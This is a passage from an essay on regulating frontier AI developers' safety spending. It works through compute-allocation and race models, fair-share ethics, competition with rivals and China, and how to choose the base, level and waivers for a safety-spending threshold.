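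Jones also doesn't say who should pay. The money could come from taxpayers, and he asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used for AI, and spend the proceeds on safety research. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100bn, easy to justify, and points out that AI companies don't take account of the risks they create for everyone else. Delaying a dangerous model could also count as spending, since most of the 4 percent of GDP that he counts for Covid-19 was activity that didn't take place.

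To apply Jones's rule to one developer, a regulator would have to start from the risk that the developer's own spending removes. At $10m each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The extra $1.6bn a year that a 25 percent compute floor would cost the invented developer would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of all of them dying by 1 in 2 million. Spending the company's entire revenue would be worthwhile for a reduction of 1 in 340,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, so a regulator could use the calculation to defend almost any requirement, and a developer could dispute almost any estimate behind it.

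Economists have a spending rule for individual firms, but it also depends on expected losses rather than revenue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on protecting computer systems. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects without protection. The limit comes from diminishing returns, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove.

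This limit depends on whose losses count. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that thieves will copy the invented developer's best model, at a cost of $2bn to the company and $50bn to the public. The company expects to lose $0.2bn a year, so its own interests would never justify spending more than about $74m on preventing the theft. Counting the public's losses as well raises the expected loss to $5.2bn and the limit to $1.9bn. Because the limit rises with the danger, it is not a fixed cap on what the company might have to sacrifice. If the expected loss were $100bn, the limit would be $37bn, almost four times the company's revenue.

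### How Gan divides a developer's compute

Gan assumes the same split of compute as the invented developer's, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the developer's total compute doubles every six months.

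The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the danger accumulates with every month that a dangerous AI system is in use, and some comes with each advance in capability, however quickly the developer makes it. Gan assumes that these two sources contribute equally when development runs at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the increase in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion.

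Gan builds in diminishing returns to safety compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns about safety by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute, s, that goes to safety. Compared with a share of 5 percent, the speed of learning is

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 25 percent speeds up learning by 62 percent.

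The cap on customers' losses, at 11.5 percent of their services, limits how much compute the regulator can take from them. Services also have diminishing returns, which Gan again models with a square root, because customers give up their least valuable uses first. Cutting the customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent takes more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they get from it, since √(35.2/45) is 0.885. The regulator can therefore move 9.8 percent of the developer's compute to safety, which raises the safety share to 14.8 percent. The invented developer would then spend $1.2bn a year on safety compute instead of $0.4bn.

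If a safety share of 25 percent were taken entirely from customers, they would lose about 25 percent of their services, more than twice what the cap allows.

### Spending early

With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. It falls further if the developer does more of its safety research at the start. All the policies in the table leave 50 percent of compute for capability research, and the last three reduce services to customers by the same 11.5 percent.

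| Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe, percent |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75.0 |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7 |
| 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52.1 |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 percent | 51.0 |

Early research helps for two reasons. First, knowledge can only reduce dangers that are still ahead, so knowledge gained near the end protects very little. Second, customers lose less service when the developer uses a given share of its compute for research early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then.

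This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's idea of a safety floor that starts at about 5 percent and rises to 25 percent. Part of the difference may be timing, because Gan's model begins when AI can automate coding, and the group would introduce its low floor before then. But the group also expects safety research to become more productive over time, whereas Gan's main results assume that a month of research is as productive at the start as at the end. In the model, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute rises over time only if the productivity of safety research more than triples during the period. Someone who expects AI to speed up safety research tenfold could accept the rest of the model and still prefer to use more of the safety compute later.

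Gan's productivity assumption also doesn't account for growth in the developer's compute. In the main version, the developer learns as much from 5 percent of its compute in the last month as in the first, even though that share includes eight times as many chips by then. If the developer learns more from larger experiments, that is another reason to do some of them later.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

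Taking compute from customers reduces the services they receive during the 18 months but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability but also exposes the public to each level for longer. On Gan's figures, the extra preparation matters more, so a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a unit taken from customers. The longer exposure would matter more if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

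How much customers lose from the delay depends on how much extra compute they can use once the 18 months are over. Gan assumes that the developer will no longer need capability research then, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share rises to 95 percent of the total, and each month of delay is a large loss to them. But chips and data centres built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers. If customers can't use any of the freed compute, they lose only the benefit of getting improved models sooner.

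| Source of the extra safety compute | Danger removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.111 |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent once capability research has ended. If customers would get more than that, the regulator should take all the extra safety compute from them, but if they would get less, it should take some from capability research as well.

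The break-even point depends on how much of a developer's compute capability research already uses. If research uses 50 percent, losing one percentage point cuts its compute by 2 percent. If it uses 65 percent, the same loss cuts its compute by about 1.5 percent and so causes less delay. Above 64 percent, taking compute from capability research is the less harmful option, even if customers could later use all the compute that research frees.

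For this reason, Gan reads the 2026 accounts as a reason to cut capability research. The share that Anthropic spent on uses other than paying customers was at least 73 percent, well above 64 percent. In 2025 it was at least 62 percent, just below that level. Because Anthropic also has more demand than it can meet, Gan infers that the company values compute for research above the revenue it could earn by selling that compute, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value capability research less than the company does, and so would trim it before rationing customers any further.

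The accounts don't give a clear answer, because the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety research. Excluding free users lowers it to about 66 percent, based on Tom's Hardware's estimates from the same filing. Also subtracting about $0.36bn for safety research brings it to 62 percent, slightly below the point at which the answer changes. Excluding internal use that isn't research would lower it further. The share also differs between developers. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research and development in 2025, and at that level customers should pay if they could use the freed compute later.

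There are two more reasons to take compute from capability research. First, studies of the market for AI services suggest that customers' benefits from extra compute diminish faster than a square root implies, so each further cut to their share does more harm. Second, once a regulator is willing to take more than about 30 percent of customers' services, taking any further compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. At that point, customers would have 22 percent of compute and safety research 28 percent. The 25 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests is therefore close to the most that should come from customers alone, even in the case where cutting capability research does the most harm.

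### How much depends on assumptions

Gan's paper takes its catastrophe probabilities as inputs and offers no new evidence for them. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, as does a figure of 40 percent for the risk under good regulation. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would lower the risk to 40 percent, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan acknowledges that this is a modelling choice and that it makes safety research productive.

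A lower initial risk changes the size of the benefit but not the advice about who should pay. If the initial risk is 25 percent, the constant safety share lowers it to 16.3 percent and the best early spending lowers it to 13.8 percent. If the initial risk is 5 percent, they lower it to 3.1 and 2.6 percent. Gan assumes that a pause would remove the same proportion of the risk in each case, so safety research is equally effective.

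The results are much worse if safety research is less productive. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of about 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. Customers would still lose about 11 percent of their services. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. If the danger instead continues from its final level and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the same policy leaves the risk above 99 percent.

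A regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan compares a fixed rule with the best choice for each of 13 possibilities. At the 11.5 percent cap, when safety research has no spillover into capability, the fixed rule leaves the risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best choice would. This supports fixing a share in advance, although the comparison covers only rules with constant shares.

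Spillover makes a much bigger difference. In Gan's test, safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as the same compute would in capability research. Each unit of safety compute then delays customers' access to better models by less, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same cap. A regulator who didn't know would leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Spillover barely changes the risk under the rule itself, which is 58.7 percent with spillover and 58.1 percent without. Gan doesn't report what happens when safety work advances capability more strongly, as it might if developers relabelled capability projects as safety.

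The paper assumes that the developer obeys the required split exactly and that its total compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator requires, although a company that earned less might buy fewer chips. It models only one developer and represents the threat from rivals as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan wrote this working paper alone, using Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and then personally checked the output. The paper came out in November 2026, so other economists have had little time to test it.

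### The objection that neither model can express

Neither model includes a right to refuse further spending on safety. In Jones's model, the same typical person pays for safety and benefits from it, and spending stops when more safety is worth less to that person than more consumption. Because nobody in the model pays for other people's sake, it can't represent a developer's complaint that it has to pay while others benefit.

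Gan's model separates the developer from the public, but it protects only the customers. In the model, the company has "no private objective", so lost profits don't count as a cost. If taking half of a developer's research compute lowered the risk within the limits on services and delay, the regulator would take it even if the investors lost everything. A regulator could add the investors' losses to the calculation, but they would be just one more cost to weigh. Scheffler and Cullity hold that a sacrifice can produce the best overall result and still be more than anyone has a duty to make. On that view, the best amount may differ from the required amount, so a better estimate of the best amount can't refute it.

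A regulator could still use the models to estimate how much a sacrifice threshold would raise the risk to the public, by adding the threshold to the calculation as a further limit. Gan's cap on customers' losses is an example. With constant shares and all the extra compute coming from customers, the chance of catastrophe is 57.7 percent under an 11.5 percent cap, 40.9 percent under a 34.5 percent cap, and 31.2 percent under a 69.1 percent cap. On Gan's assumptions, setting the cap at 11.5 percent instead of 34.5 percent therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points.

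Jones's approach would express such a cost in dollars. If a threshold saved the invented developer $1bn a year but raised the chance of everyone's death by 1 in a million, Americans would lose $3.4bn worth of safety. Legislators would then know that the public lost more than three times what the company saved. But in Sobel's example, everyone already knows that Sally will die if Joe keeps his kidney, and many people still think he may keep it. A developer that wanted the same permission would have to argue that its $1bn is like Joe's kidney, and neither model covers that question.

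## Rivals, fair shares and the cost of acting alone

Gan calculates the best safety share for a single developer, but many of developers' objections to safety spending concern their competitors. A company that moves compute into safety may lose customers to a rival that uses the same amount of compute to build a better model. If the law makes the rival spend as much on safety, neither gains an advantage, so spending that can ruin a company acting alone can do it little harm under a common rule.

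### One company alone, or two together

Suppose the invented developer has a single rival with identical accounts, so each earns $10bn a year and gives 5 percent of its compute to safety. Raising that share to 10 percent takes $0.4bn of compute. A company that takes all of that from capability research slows its research by about 5 percent (√0.9 is 0.95) and is 19 days behind after a year. Suppose also that four fifths of the market, by value, buys whichever model is better, and the rest stays with its present supplier. If both companies slow down, better models arrive a little later, so each loses $0.2bn in sales.

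| Safety shares | Invented developer's revenue, $ billion | Rival's revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 5 percent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Only the invented developer at 10 percent | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Only the rival at 10 percent | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Both at 10 percent | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Acting alone costs the developer $8bn, 40 times what it loses when both companies comply. Each company earns more at 5 percent whatever the other does, so neither will move first, even if both would accept a rule that bound them equally. If the sacrifice threshold were a tenth of revenue and counted lost sales, it would excuse a company that acts alone but wouldn't affect the common rule.

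Real customers probably don't leave this quickly. A second paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. With that figure and Gan's formula for research speed, moving 5 percent of compute from research to safety delays a developer by 18 days and lowers its chance of the prize from 33 to 32 percent. Cutting research to 5 percent of compute, the most research that the AI Futures Project's two floors would allow, delays a lone developer by 15 months and lowers its chance to 14 percent if its rivals carry on as before. Gan chose the 2.5 to make the model produce a research share of 50 percent, so the figure doesn't measure how customers behave. But if it is roughly right, a developer that makes a modest increase alone loses little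 of its chance of winning, and the complaint about rivals matters mainly for large increases.

### Murphy's fair share

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that people must help others, but that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part. Singer, by contrast, thinks a person's duty is the same however many others could help and don't.

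Suppose three equal developers ought to fund $2.4bn of shared safety research, or $0.8bn each. If two of them pay nothing, the third still owes only $0.8bn on Murphy's principle. This caps what a developer must contribute when its rivals don't do their share, but the cap depends on the size of the task and the number of contributors, whatever the developer's resources. If the task cost ten times as much, each developer would owe $8bn.

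Murphy's principle limits people's losses rather than the amount of work they do. In the two-company example, full compliance would cost each company $0.2bn, while giving 10 percent alone would cost $8bn. A developer acting alone would therefore owe only as much safety research as it could do without losing more than $0.2bn, which would be less than its half of the work.

In the usual objection to Murphy's principle, two adults come across two drowning children. One adult walks away, and the other saves one child, which is her fair share. Under the principle, she may then leave the second child to drown. Murphy accepts this and suggests that people are horrified by what leaving the child would show about her character. This answer is hard to believe when a second rescue would take almost no effort. It would be just as hard to excuse a developer that had funded its share of research and then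 ignored a cheap fix for a dangerous flaw because its rivals were ignoring it too.

A developer that neglects safety creates new danger, whereas a rich person who gives nothing to famine relief leaves the famine as bad as it was. Suppose the invented developer could protect its own model from theft and misuse for $0.8bn if its rivals were careful, but their carelessness has given criminals better hacking tools, so the same protection costs $1.1bn. The developer has to spend the $1.1bn or hold the model back, because it has a duty not to endanger people. Murphy's principle would let it stop at $0.8bn and release a model that was no longer safe enough, but that principle is about helping people. A driver who shares the road with drunks also has to leave more room, although the need for extra care is the drunks' fault. The developer could fairly ask its rivals to repay the extra $0.3bn.

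The fair-share principle is more convincing for research that benefits everyone, where it supports a mandate. A developer can reasonably refuse to do its rivals' share of that research, but that is no reason to oppose a law that makes the rivals do their own share.

### What the race models find

In Gan's race model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The required reduction in the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, is

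N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is their monthly discount rate on later income, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3 percent. Developers acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest from each developer counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

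The table shows what happens when one developer or all three limit capability research. With no limit, all three use 50 percent of their compute for this research.

| Limit on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one developer adopts it, percent | Chance if all three do, percent |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75 | 75 |
| 10 percent of compute | 68 | 52 |
| 0.06 percent of compute | 57 | 6 |

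The last limit, which would maximise the three companies' joint value, is close to a complete halt. A developer that adopts it alone almost gives up the race, but the public gets only 27 percent of the safety that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, partly because they have less competition.

Requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much less when capability research is not limited too. When every developer in the model must give 25 percent of its compute to safety, all three raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, but it would fall to 4.1 percent if the best common limit on capability research were added. The model probably overstates the problem, because its developers earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose nothing by abandoning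 them. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for customers would also prevent developers from taking all of their compute away.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a law. In their model, each company chooses a development speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances on its own at a speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading company gets ahead of safety, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Whether the companies race depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is.

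| Danger from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing, or keeping pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, a company's future profits are worth 0.40 in the model's units if both companies keep pace with safety and 0.34 if both race. But if its rival always races, a company earns slightly less by slowing down for a while than by racing too. Whether restraint is profitable therefore depends on what the company expects its rival to do.

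Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies release models six months after building them, and g is one half, a company that breaks an understanding can gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could help, because they would reduce a careful company's risk without reducing its work on safety. Their model can't be used to work out how much to spend, however, because in it safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies pay for.

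### A pledge that depends on having a lead

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses risks falling behind its rivals unless it has a long lead.

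The change is good evidence that competition limits what a company will promise, but there are two possible reasons for this. Pausing alone might cost Anthropic too much, or it might do the public too little good while other developers carry on. Only the first reason would support a cap on how much a company must sacrifice, because a limit tied to public benefit already excuses measures that achieve little. Anthropic has still shown voluntary restraint despite competition, by deciding to put off training a powerful model.

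*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among human players. Those who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The players had no boards, regulators or reputations to worry about, so the result is stronger evidence that competition encourages unsafe choices than it is of how often companies make them.

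Developers could instead make pledges that bind only if their rivals join. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that can take precautions or skip them and work faster. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both do better by rushing when the chance of disaster is below a third. Above 78 percent, they choose safety without any rule. Between those two levels, they rush although both would gain from taking care. Punishing everyone who rushes does harm when the risk is low, because rushing is then better for both developers. In the model, punishing only those who break a mutual pledge avoids that harm and still makes developers safer in the middle range.

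In this model, a disaster destroys only the benefits of the developer that took the risk. Rushing can be best under that assumption even when the chance of disaster is close to one in three, but this finding doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills other people. The idea of a mutual pledge doesn't depend on the assumption. Anthropic, for example, could promise to pause if its main rivals made the same promise.

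### Rules and subsidies that backfire

A common rule can also fail if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Each decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

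Suppose that without regulation the model's builder brings safety to 6 on some scale and the medical company raises it to 10. A new law then requires the medical company, but not the builder, to reach 9. The builder can now stop at 3, because the medical company has to make up the difference. The medical company stops at 9, so the law has made the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that in a broad class of cases, some weak rule of this kind (one requiring no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway) backfires. This doesn't happen when the rule applies only to the builder, as in proposals for frontier developers.

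In the model of a supplier and its business customer, well-chosen safety minimums for both can make the product safer and both companies richer, because each can invest knowing that the other must invest too. A company that gains from a rule in this way makes no sacrifice for a cap to limit. But two frontier developers competing for the same buyers have less to gain from each other's spending. Laufer also cautions, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

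Governments might prefer to help careful developers by making their compute cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, test this in a model where developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. The extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one is known as the safety tax, and a number θ sets its size. If both uses of compute have square-root returns, doubling both multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by

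2^(0.5 − 0.5 × θ)

The odds fall by about 30 percent when θ is 2 and rise by about 19 percent when θ is 0.5. Cheap compute for everyone is therefore dangerous when the safety tax is high but helpful when it is low.

A subsidy for one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, but only if it is so large that nobody else can compete. The subsidised developer then no longer has to compete on performance and can spend freely on safety. Smaller subsidies can do harm, because the other developers spend less on safety to keep up. Even subsidising the more cautious company reliably helps only if it is much more cautious than its rivals and no system but the winner's can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of assumptions but didn't prove them. Their subsidy lowers the price of all the developer's compute, so a grant that could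 be spent only on audited safety work might do better.

### Foreign rivals

An American mandate binds all American developers but not Chinese ones. On one view, this puts the country in the position of the company that gives 10 percent alone, so a large mandate is too risky. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

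Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He agrees that AI threatens national security but sees that as a reason for stronger rules. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* argues that the United States could require testing before release without losing its lead, if the requirement applied only to the most powerful models. That is plausible for tests costing 1 or 2 percent of a training budget, but it leaves open whether the country would keep its lead if its developers had to move a quarter of their compute to safety work.

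The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and can steal algorithms or whole models. They would gain less from copying if American models were less capable.

How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and a mandate halves their pace for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to 6 months. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying and that half slows in proportion, the lead shrinks only to 9 months. The effect would take time to appear, because copiers could first catch up with models that already exist. It would also weaken as American companies got better at preventing theft, which safety rules also require.

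A foreign rival can still make a mandate much less effective. In Gan's race model, if the common rule may delay the most advanced AI by no more than 12 months, it can lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent at best, compared with 6 percent without that limit. The AI Futures Project would tighten its ceiling on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

The argument about China applies only to mandates that slow capability research, not to those that take compute from customers. It also concerns the public's safety rather than the developer's burden. If a mandate let a more reckless country take the lead, it would avert less harm, so a benefit-linked limit would be lower. This reason to require less would be just as strong if the mandate cost developers nothing.

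### Small entrants

Rules that treat all developers alike can still favour large ones. If safety testing costs $25m a year, it takes 0.25 percent of the invented developer's revenue but 25 percent of the revenue of a company with revenue of $100m. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Han and colleagues also raise the worry that heavy regulation leaves a few big companies in control.

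A requirement set as a percentage of compute avoids this problem, because an entrant with a fifth of an established developer's compute would have to set aside only a fifth as much. But the AI Futures Project would also reserve 70 percent of compute for outside customers, and a new company may not have any customers. Such a company would have to leave most of its chips idle while it tried to build a product to sell. An established developer would lose research compute too, but it would have paying customers for the rest.

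Some of the race models suggest that fewer competitors would be safer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because each extra rival makes speed more valuable. Removing one of three developers would therefore reduce the danger about as much as making all three devote 25 percent of their compute to safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find that when the same resources are divided among more companies, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, their paper, lists consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances, along with limits on resources and a cautious public developer.

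These results don't show that a government should welcome a rule that drives out small companies. Gan's race and the two-company example both leave out the higher prices customers might pay with fewer suppliers, and the political power that one or two surviving developers might acquire. A government that wanted fewer developers could also say so and choose among them by how safely they work, instead of letting a fixed cost remove the poorest companies.

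State laws already exempt developers with lower revenue from the heaviest duties. That protects entrants from fixed costs, but it could also let a small company with a dangerous model undercut larger ones by skipping safeguards. A government could instead test small developers' models at public expense and hold those models to the same safety standard as everyone else's. The entrant would avoid a bill it couldn't pay, and people exposed to its model would be at least as well protected as people exposed to a large company's.

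## Choosing the base, the level and the exceptions

A percentage is easier on small developers than a fixed bill. Legislators setting a sacrifice threshold for AI developers would have to choose a base (what the percentage is a percentage of), a level, a rule for developers that reach it and a way of checking their accounts.

### The base

The table applies five rules to the invented developer, which has revenue of $10bn and now spends $0.5bn on safety, $0.4bn of it on compute. The figures for compute and payroll each cover only their own kind of spending.

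| Rule | Required for safety, $ billion | More than now, $ billion | Increase as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the $6bn research budget | 2.0 | 1.5 | 15 percent |
| A quarter of compute | 2.0 | 1.6 | 16 percent |
| A quarter of research payroll | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 percent |
| 1 percent of revenue | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any share of profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows assume that the company moves resources from other uses. If it buys extra chips for safety instead, its total compute grows, and so does the amount needed to reach a quarter of it. The company would have to buy $2.13bn of compute, bringing safety's share to $2.53bn out of $10.13bn. Reaching a third of the research budget with new money would take $2.25bn instead of $1.5bn.

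A law could avoid this by requiring a share of the previous year's total, as China's rule for chemical companies does with revenue. The developer could then spend $1.6bn, or 16 percent of its revenue, on compute without raising the requirement until the following year. But last year's total soon becomes out of date. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's does, a quarter of last year's compute is only about 6 percent of this year's.

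Profit is the worst of the five bases. The invented developer breaks even and Anthropic has been losing money, so neither would owe anything. A developer also has a good deal of control over its profit, and a rule based on profit would charge it for slowing its capability research. If the invented developer cut that research by $1bn, it would make a profit of $1bn and, at a rate of 10 percent, owe $0.1bn for safety.

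Revenue is harder to manipulate, and accountants already check it, but companies that live on investors' money may have little of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses rules that would apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. This spending would determine which companies the rules cover, but it could also serve as a base. Suppose a new company has a research budget of $2bn and revenue of $50m. A threshold of a tenth of revenue would excuse it from spending more than $5m on safety, while a tenth of its research budget would raise that limit to $200m.

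Under both a mandate and a threshold, a developer gains by making the base look small and its safety work look large. A smaller base lowers both the amount a mandate requires and the amount of spending at which a threshold excuses the developer from doing more. To reduce its revenue, a developer could sell through a partner that keeps most of what customers pay. It could shrink its research budget by classing researchers as product engineers. That is risky if it also claims tax relief for research, because the tax office will have the higher figure. A payroll base would encourage it to use contractors and AI agents instead of employees.

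Compute is harder to hide because chips need buildings and electricity, but a developer could rent some of it through another company or give its safety team the oldest chips. The law would need to count affiliates' compute and measure it by the calculations the chips can do. Otherwise, a developer could give its safety team a quarter of its chips but only a tenth of its computing power. Another advantage of a compute base is that it grows with the size of the models a company can train, so a company with few sales but many chips gets no special treatment.

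### The level

Suppose spending another $1.5bn to bring safety up to a third of the research budget would avert $3bn of expected harm. The tests from ethics and from other safety law set different limits on what the developer must spend on this extra work.

| Test | Most that the developer must spend | Must it spend the $1.5bn? |
|---|---|---|
| Prerogative with M = 3 | $1bn | No |
| Cost-benefit balance | $3bn | Yes |
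| Gross disproportion with a factor of 3 | $9bn | Yes |
| Feasibility | As much as the industry can survive | Yes, unless the industry would collapse |

Only the prerogative excuses the developer, by letting it count its own losses three times over. But that test fits a company worst when its own models create the danger. Gross disproportion, the British test, could require nine times as much, or 90 percent of the company's revenue. Under the American feasibility test, a cost of 15 percent of revenue is far above the 1 percent at which workplace regulators start to look more closely, so they would have to study whether the industry could afford it. Developers that could comply by moving compute out of capability research would find it hard to argue that the cost threatened their industry's survival.

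A sacrifice threshold of a tenth of revenue, or $1bn, would also excuse the developer from the work. If the threshold applies to all safety spending, the developer already spends half that amount. Unlike the prerogative, the threshold would excuse the developer no matter how much harm the work would prevent.

All these answers treat the $1.5bn as a single purchase, but safety spending has diminishing returns. The next table splits the money into three equal parts, with invented figures for the harm each part averts.

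| Part of the extra spending | Harm averted | Prerogative, M = 3 | Cost-benefit balance | Gross disproportion, factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $0.5bn | $2.0bn | Must spend | Must spend | Must spend |
| Second $0.5bn | $0.7bn | May decline | Must spend | Must spend |
| Third $0.5bn | $0.3bn | May decline | May decline | Must spend |
| Total required | | $0.5bn | $1.0bn | $1.5bn |

The prerogative no longer excuses the developer completely, because the first $0.5bn averts so much harm that even a company with M at 3 has to spend it. The cost-benefit test, which approved the whole $1.5bn, now rejects the last third. Whoever decides how to group the measures can therefore change the result. A developer could get a cheap, valuable safeguard rejected by grouping it with an expensive, useless one, and a regulator could get the useless one approved in the same way. Considering measures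 in order of the harm they avert per dollar prevents both, to the extent that anyone can estimate the harm.

None of this gives a figure for a flat threshold. Legislators could start from what developers already spend, but that would reward the industry for spending little. They could also vary the figure with the danger. China's rules do this for builders, who set aside a share of the cost of each project. According to a Linyi government template for building companies, the share is 3.5 percent for mines, 3 percent for railways and housing, and 1.5 percent for roads and ports. An AI law could likewise require a higher share of the cost of a model that can help design viruses than of one that can't. This would restore some of the link to benefits that a flat threshold lacks, without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of disaster.

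Legislators might prefer to leave the figure to experts. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest that government bodies such as the AI safety institutes may be able to name the main areas of research and perhaps the relative amounts developers should spend on each. They would keep any duty to do safety research fairly abstract for now, because experts agree on some promising directions but not on which matter most. A law that fixed the total and let developers choose the projects would be consistent with this, although developers might choose projects that help them sell more.

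### When a developer reaches the cap

A threshold needs a rule for cases where a developer reaches it and useful safety work remains. The law could let the developer stop spending, have the public pay for the remaining work, or make the developer halt the activity that requires it.

The case for a waiver is strongest for shared research, because a developer that stops paying for it exposes nobody to a new danger, and others can still fund the rest.

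A waiver is much harder to defend when it covers the developer's own models. Suppose two companies have each built a model that needs a $0.8bn safeguard, and required spending is capped at a tenth of revenue. The company with revenue of $10bn has to install the safeguard, but a rival with revenue of $1bn may stop spending at $0.1bn and release its model without the safeguard. The poorer company can therefore run the greater risk and undercut its rival, which is why the British regulator, HSE, ignores ability to pay. A rich group would also have a reason to put its most dangerous project into a poor subsidiary.

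Poor companies often build weaker models, so defenders of the cap could reply that their waivers matter less. This reply is stronger if the cap's base is compute, but a poor company can also copy a stronger model cheaply. A better reply is to exclude small companies from the scheme and test their models at public expense. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation limits its blueprint for federal rules to a handful of well-resourced developers, where it thinks the main risks are. Excluding small companies removes most of the hardship cases, but it fails if an excluded company builds something dangerous.

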